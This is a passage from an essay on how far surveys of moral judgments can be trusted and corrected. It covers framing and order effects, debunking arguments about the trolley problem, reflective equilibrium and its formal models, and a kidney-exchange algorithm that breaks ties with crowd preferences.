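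| Group | Oxygen: act first | Oxygen: omission first | Vest: act first | Vest: omission first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 21% | 37% | 44% | 33% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 18% | 34% | 42% | 23% |
| Philosophers | 17% | 29% | 38% | 25% |
| Philosophers with a PhD in ethics | 20% | 29% | 38% | 17% |

Order affected the philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's, although the difference for the ethics PhDs in the oxygen case was not statistically significant. Reading about the act first lowered the share answering "equal" in one scenario and raised it in the other, so a researcher could not measure a single order bias and subtract it everywhere.

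The order of the scenarios also changed which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards. The doctrine of double effect implies that killing one person as a means of saving several others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. 62% of the philosophers who had seen the side-effect cases first agreed, compared with 46% of those who had first seen the cases of killing as a means. This weakens the case for using experts' principles to correct the public's judgments.

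Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested whether time to think would help. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), they recruited hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy and a comparison group with degrees in other subjects. Both groups judged versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path.

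Participants also answered versions of the "Asian disease" problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people, and participants must choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. Of Tversky and Kahneman's participants, 72% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, but 22% chose it when the same result was described as 400 people dying.

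Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the philosophers were no less affected than the other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it made no difference. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they knew these problems, had held a stable opinion on them beforehand, or were experts on the issues in question. So a researcher who wants to apply Rawls's test of stability has to check whether people's answers stay the same, rather than ask them how settled their views are.

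The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong concluded from earlier framing studies that moral intuitions are unreliable, and that nobody is justified in trusting one without support from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton replies that reliability depends on how often framing changes the verdict, not just on whether it has an effect. In the Mazda study the two groups differed by 22 percentage points, so she estimates a 22% chance that a randomly chosen participant would have answered differently in the other order. Across the thirty statistically significant effects in her review, the chance that a judgment would have stayed the same averaged 80% and ranged from 60% to 96%. Sinnott-Armstrong's example of an unacceptable probability of error was 45%.

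Her reading has a good deal in its favor. Her average leaves out the comparisons that found no significant effect, and leaving them out would have raised it. Most of the scenarios are strange dilemmas, and she expects smaller effects on everyday questions about which people feel strongly, though she admits this is still unconfirmed. If the two frames are equally common, a person whose verdict depends on the frame is right half the time, so a 20% chance of switching means that frames cause errors in about 10% of judgments.

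But the 20% is itself a minimum. Comparing two groups reveals only the net change, and people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. If *p* is the share saying yes under one frame and *q* the share under the other, then

|*p* − *q*| ≤ share of people who would switch ≤ the smaller of (*p* + *q*) and (2 − *p* − *q*).

For the Mazda story, the share is between 22% and 46%. For the philosophers' views on double effect, it is between 16% and 92%, a range too wide to be much use. A better estimate requires asking the same people about both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four kinds of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

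Real situations may also contain several frames at once. If three frames operated independently and each had a 20% chance of deciding the verdict, at least one would decide it 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Demaree-Cotton considers this objection and answers that nobody had yet studied how frames combine.

McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled the published experiments on the effect of describing the same options by their good or their bad outcomes. The average effect was half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.50). It fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. If people say yes when their inclination passes some threshold, inclinations follow a bell curve, and opinion is evenly split under one wording, then a shift of 0.50 would change the split from 50–50 to about 69–31. That change is close to Demaree-Cotton's one in five. A shift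 of 0.22 would change the split to 59–41. The corrected figure seems safer to plan with, and it is still large enough to decide a close vote.

Demaree-Cotton's review excluded studies that asked what someone would choose, or what a person should do without making clear that the question was a moral one, because choosing an action is different from judging whether it is right. That restriction is reasonable for a philosopher studying moral beliefs, but she notes that questions about preferences and decisions seem to produce rather large effects. Her 80% may therefore be too optimistic for a survey that asks which patient to treat or whom a car should spare.

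For most datasets, the sensible remedy is to randomize the order and wording, then mark the items whose answers change. If two versions of an item yield 88% and 66%, averaging them gives 77%, which depends less on one arbitrary choice but isn't necessarily correct. Whether to discard people as well depends on whether the same people are swayed each time, which the studies Demaree-Cotton reviewed had not established. If a fifth of people are swayed every time, a researcher could find and drop them, but if everybody is swayed a fifth of the time, dropping people would achieve nothing. Demaree-Cotton suspects the truth is somewhere in between.

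### Debunking a judgment by its origin

Framing experiments catch a trivial influence in the act. A debunking argument is more ambitious, because it aims to discredit a whole class of judgments by explaining where they come from. The most famous one concerns the trolley problem and draws on work by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who in 2001 scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. "Personal" dilemmas such as Footbridge produced more activity in regions associated with emotion than "impersonal" ones such as Switch. In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer built an argument on this finding, which runs roughly as follows:

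1. Most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the man, though each kills one to save five.
2. They do so because the thought of pushing somebody to his death sets off a strong emotional response, and the thought of throwing a switch does not.
3. Evolution explains the difference. For most of human history people could hurt each other only at close range, so humans evolved an alarm at hands-on violence and none at switches.
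4. It has no moral importance whether our distant ancestors could have killed someone in this way.
5. The verdict against pushing therefore deserves no weight, and we should go by the judgment that five deaths are worse than one.

Greene (2008) extended the point from Footbridge to deontological judgments in general, which treat some acts as wrong even when they lead to better results. He suspects that much deontological philosophy is an elaborate rationalization of such emotional alarms. If he and Singer are right, a researcher could set aside a large share of people's refusals to harm one person to save several, and the majority judgment would reverse in many cases.

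Selim Berker replied in "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009) that the conclusion rests entirely on step 4, a moral claim that no brain scan could establish. Anyone who already accepts that closeness is irrelevant can dismiss a judgment that depends on it, whichever part of the brain produced the judgment, but someone who rejects step 4 has no reason to be moved by steps 2 and 3. A defender of the common verdict can say that pushing uses a man's body as a brake, that this matters a great deal, and that the emotion is a response to it. Berker adds that the comparison is one-sided because it considers whether a process responds to things that don't matter but not whether it misses things that do. Nobody had shown that the reasoning behind "five is more than one" misses nothing that matters.

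Greene (2014) accepts that science needs a moral premise to reach a moral conclusion, but he thinks it can show that people's judgments conflict with a premise they already hold. If a study found that juries punish black defendants more harshly, nearly everyone would agree that the verdicts were tainted, though the jurors might not have noticed their bias. This seems right, and it is how an experiment can help correct a record.

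The debunking argument helps less with Footbridge. In experiments that Greene and colleagues published in 2009, about three in ten people approved of pushing the man, and about six in ten approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by remote control. Few would defend a moral difference between pushing him and pressing a button, so some of the disapproval of pushing looks suspect. But roughly four in ten people disapproved even of using the trapdoor. The argument doesn't discredit their judgments, because the man still dies as a means of stopping the trolley.

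The order experiments cast more doubt on the judgment that Singer wants to keep. In a study by Lanteri and colleagues (2008), which Demaree-Cotton includes, 94% of participants called it acceptable to divert the trolley when Switch came first, and 78% did when it came after Footbridge. Approval of pushing in Footbridge barely changed (46% and 48%). A researcher who discarded unstable judgments would therefore discard the one about Switch and keep the one about Footbridge. Singer could reasonably reply that a strong emotion is stable whether or not it is right, but that would make stability a weaker sign of good judgment than Rawls hoped.

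In "Evolutionary Debunking Arguments" (2011), Guy Kahane objects that the argument is hard to limit to the beliefs it targets. He reduces all such arguments to two premises, that some process explains why people hold a belief and that this process does not track the truth. Natural selection presumably also helped lead people to think that pain is bad and that they should look after their children. If selection doesn't track moral truth, those beliefs are undermined too, along with the belief that five deaths are worse than one. Kahane concludes that evolutionary debunking, if it works at all, leads to scepticism about values in general.

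Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek (2012) argued that evolutionary explanations don't discredit every moral judgment. Evolution favours those who help their relatives and allies, so they thought it couldn't explain the belief that everyone's good counts equally, which must come from reason. Even if they are right, that belief leaves open what is good for anyone. A utilitarian still needs the premise that suffering is bad, and evolution can easily explain why we believe it.

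Kahane also points out that the argument presupposes moral facts that hold independently of what people think, because otherwise there is no independent truth that evolved judgments could fail to match. Constructivists can therefore dismiss the argument. Rawls had already rejected this kind of objection when he called the actual causes of considered judgments interesting but irrelevant to his method. Yet he screened out judgments influenced by fear or private gain, which are also causes, so he apparently considered causes irrelevant only for judgments that had passed this filter.

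### What the filters can do without a moral premise

Some exclusions need only logic and ordinary facts. A researcher can drop respondents who answered faster than anyone can read, misunderstood the case, or gave opposite verdicts when asked the same question twice. The researcher can also drop verdicts that rest on a checkable falsehood, like the clerk's. Excluding the patient's brother requires the further assumption that having something to gain distorts judgment, but psychologists can test that.

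Comparing answers to two different descriptions is harder, because somebody has to decide whether the difference matters. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) used a story in which a traveller, either "you" or "Jim", can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among philosophers, 36% said that "you" would be morally obliged to shoot, but only 9% said this of "Jim". Among other participants, the figures were 19% for "you" and 53% for "Jim". The experiment can't settle whether the change of person is morally relevant. Sinnott-Armstrong treats it as irrelevant and the answers as unreliable, while Demaree-Cotton thinks it may well be relevant, since people know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

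Discarding bad answers can also make a shared error look more widely accepted. Suppose that 70% of a Roman sample accepted infant exposure, but a fifth of the sample had answered at random, split evenly between accepting and rejecting it. Without the random answers, acceptance rises to 75%. Removing the slave dealers, or the people with false beliefs about what became of the infants, might lower it a little.

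Rawls's condition of stability could count more heavily against the majority view. If enough of the Stoics and Jews who objected to exposing infants counted as competent judges, then competent judges disagreed, and nobody's verdict on exposure would qualify as considered. Neither the majority's judgments nor the dissenters' would then count as evidence, and the surveyor would have no answer. To conclude that exposing a healthy infant was wrong, the surveyor would have to hold that the infant's interests count as much as the parents', a moral principle that most of the respondents did not apply.

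## When may a general principle overrule a considered judgment?

Even careful, disinterested judgments can conflict with a principle that the same people find convincing, and then one of the two has to change. The dominant way of settling such conflicts in moral philosophy is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named and made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Nelson Goodman had already proposed a similar procedure for justifying rules of logic, as Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*

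### Changing the principle or changing the judgment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments. In outline, a person who uses it does the following:

1. Collect considered judgments, the ones made under conditions that favour judging well.
2. Look for principles that would explain these judgments and also give answers in new cases.
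3. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, weigh the arguments for each and change one of them.
4. Repeat until the principles and the judgments agree.

Return to the hospital committee that has one liver for a drinker and a non-drinker in equal need. Suppose that a new member joins with four considered judgments:

- The drinker should wait behind the non-drinker.
- A climber hurt in a fall should not wait behind a pedestrian hurt just as badly by a car.
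- A nurse who caught a disease on a ward where she had volunteered to work should not wait behind other patients.
- Nobody should receive an organ that can't help them.

The member first tries the principle that patients whose own choices made them ill should wait behind those who were unlucky. This explains her view of the drinker, but it also implies that the nurse should wait behind the unlucky, because the nurse chose to work on that ward. The member is much surer about the nurse than about the principle, so she gives up the principle.

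She then tries another principle, that doctors should rank patients by need and likely benefit and ignore how they became ill. It fits her judgments about the climber, the nurse and the useless transplant, but not her judgment about the drinker. She looks for a difference that would justify an exception. The drinker knew the risk, but so did the climber. Drinking is less admirable than nursing, but she doesn't want hospitals to rank patients by how admirably they live. Since she can't find a difference she would accept in other cases, she keeps the principle and gives up her judgment about the drinker.

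A colleague with the same four judgments might adopt a different principle, that patients who ignored a doctor's repeated warnings should wait. Together with a rule against useless transplants, this principle fits all four judgments, so he doesn't need to revise any of them.

New facts can also lead people to abandon a principle. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025), an introduction to a collection of papers, gives an example from the philosopher Manuel Cordes. British law long barred courts from trying a person twice for the same crime. Once DNA testing could show that a court had acquitted a guilty person, the rule clashed with people's moral judgments about such cases, and the law abandoned it, at least for serious crimes. People may not have changed their minds about justice, but they had learned something about evidence that changed what the old principle implied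 in practice.

### What wide equilibrium adds

The colleague may have made up his principle about warnings just to protect his view of the drinker. Philosophers call the result a narrow equilibrium, a set of principles that match a person's initial judgments after minor adjustments. Norman Daniels argued against stopping there in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979). He thought that if a moral theory consists only of judgments and the principles that generate them, nobody can justify accepting it without giving the judgments a privileged status.

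In a wide equilibrium, the principles also have to hold up against rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and the person's beliefs about other subjects. In the drinker's case, these include how far people can control an addiction, what makes someone responsible for an outcome, and what hospitals are for. The colleague would have to ask whether diabetics who ignore advice about their diet should wait too, because if he says no, his principle just describes how he feels about alcohol.

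People can also invent background beliefs to suit a verdict. Suppose the colleague argues that heavy drinkers are fully responsible for their drinking, and his only reason is that they deserve to wait. He has stated the same judgment twice. Daniels therefore required background theories to rest at least partly on judgments other than the ones the principles are meant to explain. Some philosophers consider this requirement unnecessary, because someone who invents background beliefs to suit a verdict isn't reflecting. But people often do this without noticing, and the requirement gives a critic something definite to check.

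Nobody can complete a wide equilibrium. Rawls wanted people to consider every plausible set of principles and all the relevant arguments, but he doubted that anyone could, so he settled for comparing his own theory with a few familiar rivals. The method also has no formula for step 3. A principle may overrule a judgment when the person has looked for a relevant difference, failed to find one, and still has better reasons for the principle than for the judgment. The person reflecting decides how much better those reasons must be.

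### Revisable principles and fixed constraints

Rawls was confident that racial discrimination and religious intolerance are unjust, and he expected any acceptable theory of justice to fit these convictions. But he called them "provisional fixed points". Someone reflecting on justice holds them firmly, though they could in principle give them up.

A fixed constraint, by contrast, is not open to revision. Suppose a company trains a model on a million moral verdicts from online workers and adds a rule that a patient's race must never affect who gets treatment. The rule changes the model's output, but the company has not arranged for any verdict, argument or discovery to change the rule. It therefore has not carried out Rawls's method, even though its finished system contains both judgments and principles. The same rule could have come out of a reflective equilibrium, so its wording doesn't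 show whether it is a fixed constraint. That depends on what would lead the company to amend it.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that reflective equilibrium excludes two ideas: that people can single out some class of judgments or principles in advance as justified on another basis, and that they should leave some class of considered judgments out of the process. A company that declares its rules untouchable adopts the first idea, and if it also deletes every verdict that contradicts the rules, it adopts the second.

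The crowd workers don't adjust their judgments either. The committee member changed her mind when she gave up her view of the drinker, but a worker whose verdict is overridden by a rule has changed nothing and will probably never hear about it. Alice Baderin (2017) proposes a version of the method in which a philosopher does the reflecting and uses the public's judgments about particular cases, partly because the public did not form them with a theory in mind. The philosopher may reject some of these judgments, but someone who never adapts a theory to what the public thinks is not seriously using the method. The encyclopedia notes a difficulty with this version also, which is that the philosopher can't adjust judgments that belong to other people.

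Fixed constraints can still be a good idea. A hospital may want a ban on racial discrimination because the ban should hold even when the staff's judgments or the data favor discriminating. Constitutions entrench rights for a similar reason. A group could even reach a rule by reflection and then freeze it, but it would need a further argument that the danger of giving up a good rule under pressure is greater than the danger of being stuck with a bad one. That seems easy to show for a ban on racial discrimination, but it would be much harder for a rule about drinkers. The committee member's first principle, for example, could have been frozen too early.

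### Can prejudices justify one another?

Soon after Rawls's book appeared, R. M. Hare (1973) and Peter Singer (1974) objected that prejudice, religious upbringing and unexamined dogma shape people's moral convictions. In 1979 Richard Brandt argued that how strongly people believe something is a fact about them, and he saw no reason to think that it shows how credible the belief is. Making such beliefs agree doesn't make them credible either, since a novel can also be coherent. In 1985 he wrote that Rawls's method seemed to amount to "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

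A Roman father might believe that the head of a household decides who joins it, that a newborn belongs to no household until he accepts it, and that a family should not raise more children than it can feed. These beliefs all permit him to leave an unwanted infant outdoors, and step 3 never starts because there is no conflict between them to resolve.

Defenders answer that the objection applies to narrow equilibrium. In wide equilibrium, evidence that a conviction comes from prejudice is a reason to revise it. Even Singer's argument against trusting the common verdict on pushing a man in front of a trolley can enter the process as a background theory. Singer complained in 2005 that a method able to absorb every criticism is "close to vacuous". Scanlon concedes most of the charge but replies that the method still rules out the two ideas he listed.

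The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections to screening out prejudices before starting. Screening would require moral criteria, which might conflict with whatever theory the person would accept after considering all the arguments. It can also remove the wrong judgments. For example, someone on the far right may feel a faint and confused attraction to equality alongside many confident convictions. A filter that keeps only confident judgments would discard that attraction, which could have led to a change of mind. Majority labels have a similar effect on a dataset when they erase a dissenting minority, because they remove the judgments that would support a principle that might have vindicated the dissenters.

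Beisbart and Brun think people can reasonably expect the method to expose beliefs that are unjustified by their holders' own standards. They think critics who expect it to turn arbitrary inputs into sensible results are asking for alchemy. They give the example of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of red at roulette makes black more likely. A person's intuitions about gambling may agree perfectly with this belief, but anyone who has reason to accept probability theory also has reason to give the belief up.

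The example makes correction look easier than it is in ethics. Gamblers who ignore probability theory lose money, and mathematicians have independent grounds for the theory. Evidence can also correct a factual prejudice, such as the clerk's belief that transplants never succeed in drinkers. But the imaginary Roman father has made no factual mistake, and the background theories available to him came from the same society as his judgments. A Stoic neighbour might have unsettled him by asking why a child's claim to life depends on anyone's acceptance, a question he might not have raised himself in years of reflection.

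Beisbart and Brun also hold that some judgments must be credible independently of how well they fit together before coherence can make them more credible. Similarly, if three witnesses describe the same robber without having spoken to each other, their agreement is strong evidence if each had some chance of seeing him, but no evidence if none of them was there. Brandt would ask how anyone knows which moral judgments resemble the witnesses who were there. Beisbart and Brun reply that people's sense of what is credible probably tracks credibility reasonably well, and that anyone who denies this must be a sceptic about all justification. This is a fair answer to a general sceptic, but it is less reassuring about a particular topic on which a whole society has an interest in being wrong.

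Another reply appeals to disagreement. Folke Tersman, whose paper Brun and colleagues summarize, argues that people should stop treating their own judgment as considered when they find that equally competent judges disagree with it. Like Rawls's condition of stability, this would disqualify both the Stoic's judgment and the father's. Tersman accepts that this leaves fewer judgments for deciding between rival theories.

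In the defenders' most important concession, Scanlon writes that somebody can be well informed and conscientious, reach equilibrium, and still not be justified in accepting the resulting principles. The encyclopedia compares this person to a scientist who follows every laboratory procedure but is unshakeably committed to creationism. If this is right, a researcher can't defend a corrected record merely by saying that its principles and judgments now agree. The researcher has to defend the particular inputs and revisions, one at a time if necessary.

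### Giving an equilibrium a score

Much of this debate depends on how hard the method pushes people to revise, which verbal descriptions leave vague. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a model of the method that a computer can run. The model represents a topic as a list of sentences, some of which imply or contradict others. A person's judgments, called commitments, are the sentences that person accepts, and a theory is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. The model covers narrow equilibrium, although the paper suggests ways to include background theories.

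Three quantities, each at most 1, measure how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

- **Account (*A*)** is high when the theory implies the commitments and little else. It falls for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply. It falls by less for every implication on which the person has no view.
- **Systematicity (*S*)** is high when few principles imply many sentences.
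- **Faithfulness (*F*)** is high when the person has kept the commitments that he or she started with. Adding new ones costs nothing.

With *C* for the current commitments, *C*₀ for the initial ones and *T* for the theory, the overall score is

*Z*(*C*, *T* | *C*₀) = α_A · *A*(*C*, *T*) + α_S · *S*(*T*) + α_F · *F*(*C* | *C*₀),

where the three weights α are not negative and add up to 1. The computer picks the theory that scores best given the initial commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, then a theory again, and stops when nothing changes. Each change raises the score, so the process can't go round in circles and always ends.

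In one example, a person starts with four commitments. A single principle implies three of them and contradicts the fourth. By the end of the process, the person has adopted the principle and reversed the fourth commitment. In another example, the five initial commitments are divided between two incompatible principles that would do equally well, and a random choice decides which one the person adopts.

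The formulas show why the person in the first example reverses the fourth commitment. Account and faithfulness both have the form 1 − (*D*/*N*)², where *D* adds up the penalties and *N* is the number of sentences, here seven. Suppose the person accepts the principle and everything else it implies. Keeping the fourth commitment leaves one contradiction, so *A* = 1 − (1/7)² ≈ 0.98 and *F* = 1. Reversing it gives *A* = 1 and *F* ≈ 0.98. Systematicity is the same either way, so the person should reverse the commitment if α_A is greater than α_F and keep it if α_F is greater. Because *D*/*N* is squared, two contradictions would lower account by about 0.08, four times as much as one.

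Beisbart and colleagues set the weights in their examples at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. They don't claim that these are the right weights for reflective equilibrium in general. An invented case with larger differences shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the committee member gets the following values for keeping or revising her judgment about the drinker:

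| | *A* | *S* | *F* | Score with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Score with weights 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the judgment | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.675 | 0.90 |
| Revise the judgment | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

She should revise her judgment under the first set of weights and keep it under the second, although the drinker, the evidence and the principle are the same in both cases. Revising raises account by 0.3 and lowers faithfulness by 0.2, so it is the better choice whenever 0.3 · α_A is greater than 0.2 · α_F, that is, whenever account weighs more than two thirds as much as faithfulness.

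### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues ran their model from 500 random sets of initial commitments. The process reached the best possible score in 95% of the runs. In three quarters of those runs, it reached what they call a full equilibrium, where the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

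*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) tested the original model and three variants over a much wider range of weights and starting points. Full equilibria were rather uncommon overall, and the results depended so heavily on the set-up that Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about which variant is best. Two of the variants replace the squared penalties with simple proportional ones. For these, the *Summary* chapter reports that the best state changes abruptly with the weights. Its theory always matches the commitments exactly if account outweighs faithfulness, and it keeps every initial commitment if faithfulness outweighs account. Brandt's complaint about re-shuffled prejudices is therefore accurate for some weights but not for others.

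The same chapter points out a flaw in the model's measure of systematicity. Any theory with just one principle gets the maximum score, however little it covers. "Drinkers go to the back of the queue" would count as just as systematic as "equal needs deserve equal treatment". Freivogel and Cacean discuss several replacements, none of which has all six properties they wanted.

The simulations are also much smaller than real moral problems. Freivogel and Cacean used between 12 and 18 sentences, not counting negations. A reconstruction of a single philosophical article on the trolley problem needed 25. A person can accept, reject or ignore each sentence, so 25 sentences give 3²⁵, or roughly 850 billion, possible sets of commitments to compare at each step. Nobody knows yet whether the findings carry over to problems that large or larger.

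Several studies have looked at whether people who start from different views would end up agreeing. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated a community and found it surprisingly difficult to get its members to converge on a small number of equilibria, even though every individual reached one. In later work, described by Brun and colleagues, they let the simulated people tell each other how they had classified cases, and more communication made a shared principle more likely. But agreement among people who follow each other's precedents is weak evidence that they are right, because their judgments are not independent, as Condorcet's theorem requires.

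Freivogel studied the same question with a version of Beisbart and colleagues' model. Brun and colleagues report that simulated people with different starting points seldom reached the same position, although reflection moved their positions closer together and left fewer of them incompatible. A researcher who hopes to replace a divided record with one agreed set of principles should expect to be left with several.

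### What could justify the weights?

Beisbart and colleagues consider three ways of setting the weights. Philosophers could look for values that make the model behave as supporters of reflective equilibrium expect. The weights could depend on the topic and context. Or each person could choose their own weights, but then the method would give them little guidance.

The first suggestion helps clarify what philosophers mean by the term, but as a justification it is circular, because people who pick the weights for their pleasing results can't then offer those results as evidence that the weights are right. The drawback of letting each person choose is that somebody with a prejudice to protect can put nearly all the weight on faithfulness and report having reached equilibrium.

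Letting the context decide is more promising, as long as we specify which features of the context matter. For faithfulness, the relevant features depend on why we should respect the initial judgments. One reason that Beisbart and colleagues mention is that these judgments have some credibility. In that case, α_F should depend on how reliable the people who made them are, and evidence that their answers change with the order of the questions is a reason to lower it. Another reason is to avoid changing the subject. Beisbart and Brun remark that a theory on which promises have no force is hardly a theory of promises. This reason requires only that a few central judgments survive, so a small α_F is enough.

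People who see the record as a binding verdict would set α_F close to 1, even if the answers are unreliable. The dispute about weights is therefore partly the older dispute about how much authority a record of moral judgments has.

Researchers often don't need exact weights. Beisbart and colleagues proved that if two sets of weights lead to the same best states, every mixture of the two does as well. A researcher can therefore try the most extreme weights that anyone would defend. If they all favour the same revision, so does every mixture of them. If they don't, as in the case of the drinker, an honest report would give the tipping point (two thirds in that case) and let readers decide which side of it their own weights fall on.

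### When a simple theory should beat a stubborn case

Suppose a student measures how far a spring stretches under ten loads, using a ruler and an unsteady hand. A straight line slightly misses most of the points. A wiggly curve can pass through all ten, but it also fits the student's measurement errors, so it will predict the next measurement badly. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, the philosopher Nick Beckstead likens moral theorizing to fitting a curve to noisy data. On this analogy, judgments about cases are the points, and a theory with a special exception for each awkward case is the wiggly curve.

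A small calculation shows what the analogy implies. Suppose a simple principle implies that an act is fine. A rival theory is identical except for an added clause that makes this one act wrong. Before considering the act, someone thinks the simple principle *k* times as probable as the rival. Judgments about such acts are correct with probability *r*. The person now considers the act, and it seems wrong. By Bayes' rule,

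odds on the simple principle = *k* · (1 − *r*) / *r*.

If *r* is 0.9, the principle should overrule the judgment only if it was more than nine times as probable as the rival to begin with. If *r* is 0.7, 2.4 times as probable is enough. An *r* of 0.9 would be about right if the order and wording effects in Demaree-Cotton's review were the only source of error, which they surely aren't.

Several persistent judgments against a principle are much harder to dismiss than one. If *n* judgments go against the principle and their errors are independent, the required factor is (*r*/(1 − *r*))^*n*, which is 81 for two judgments at *r* = 0.9. This is a reason to think the committee member was right to treat her two principles differently, since her views of both the nurse and the climber counted against the first, while only her view of the drinker counted against the second. But if sympathy for brave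 people produced her views of both the nurse and the climber, those views are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

A simple principle should overrule a considered judgment when people often misjudge cases of that kind, the case is isolated, and an exception would have no rationale beyond preserving the judgment. The argument for overruling it is much stronger if someone can also explain the mistake. The principle's neatness alone is not a good enough reason.

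The weakest part of the argument is *k*. Some of it comes from the principle's success in other cases, which is ordinary evidence. The rest comes from a preference for simplicity, which physicists have better grounds for than moral philosophers do, since they have often used simple laws to predict measurements that nobody had yet made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "anti-theorists" who doubt that ethics has systematic principles at all. On their view, *k* may be below 1, and a theory full of exceptions might be accurate. Constructivists have a different difficulty, because they have to read *r* as the chance that a judgment would survive reflection, and how much survives itself depends on the weights.

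Like majority voting, curve-fitting can't remove an error that all the judgments share. Worse, it can remove a correct judgment for disagreeing with mistaken ones. A man might think in case after case that foreigners may be left to fend for themselves, yet keep feeling that he should have helped one foreigner he saw drowning. A simple principle fits all his judgments except that one. On the formula above, he should probably treat his feeling as noise.

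## Can people's own reflection do the correcting?

The man who kept feeling that he should have helped the drowning foreigner might work out for himself which of his judgments to give up if he learned more and thought for longer. Some philosophers hope to correct whole records by idealization, which means predicting what people would judge if they were informed, consistent and impartial.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg developed this idea for hospitals in their 2021 paper *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. They begin with a transplant surgeon who learned at 3 a.m. that a kidney donor had died in a car crash. The surgeon had a few minutes to choose a recipient. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. They want a computer to predict what such a surgeon would say if he were informed, clear-headed and impartial. They argue that this imposes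 no outside standard on him, because most people already criticize others for judging out of ignorance, confusion or bias.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take as their model a prediction by US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall. In 1972 he wrote that most Americans lacked the facts they needed to judge the death penalty and would reject it if they had them. Researchers can test such a prediction by informing people and then asking what they think. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study by Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar as confirming Marshall's prediction.

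### Public judgments in a kidney exchange

Sinnott-Armstrong had already helped build part of such a system. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. A husband who can't give a kidney to his wife, for example, may be able to give one to a stranger whose sister can give one to the wife. In a large pool, software searches for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public judgments to break the ties.

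The researchers first asked 100 workers on Mechanical Turk to name four features of patients that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Eighty people said that age should count and ten said it shouldn't. For aspects of health that people can control, such as diet and drug use, the figures were 53 and 5. For other health problems unrelated to kidney disease, they were 44 and 9. The researchers kept these three categories. They dropped the next one, whether the patient has dependents, because only 18 people said it should count, although only five said it shouldn't.

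These counts partly reflect what came to participants' minds. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that more people might have wanted to take criminal records into account if asked directly.

The researchers then combined two versions of each feature into eight imaginary patients. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. A new group of 289 workers chose which patient in each of the 28 possible pairs should receive the only kidney.

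| Age | Drinking | Other health problem | How often people chose this patient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | None | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | None | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

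The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. If patients *i* and *j* have scores *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ, the model puts the probability that a respondent chooses *i* at

P(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

The scores therefore imply that people will choose the top patient over the second about 81% of the time (1/1.236). They measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another. As Freedman and colleagues point out, they don't show that saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second.

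The modified software first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number. It never reduces the number of transplants to favour a preferred patient. The researchers had only asked people to choose between two patients, so they had no evidence about whether people would save two favoured patients over three others.

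The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years each. With or without the scores, about 62% of patients found a match. Without the scores, every type of patient had roughly that chance, but with them, the top type found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all the change affected patient-donor pairs with hard-to-match blood types, where the patient has type O or the donor has type AB. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the results hardly changed.

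This last result means that the survey doesn't have to measure exact weights, which people find hard to state. But the order matters a great deal. If people ranked the young patient with cancer above the young heavy drinker because they misunderstood the cancer, the software would apply that mistaken ranking and drinkers would lose transplants.

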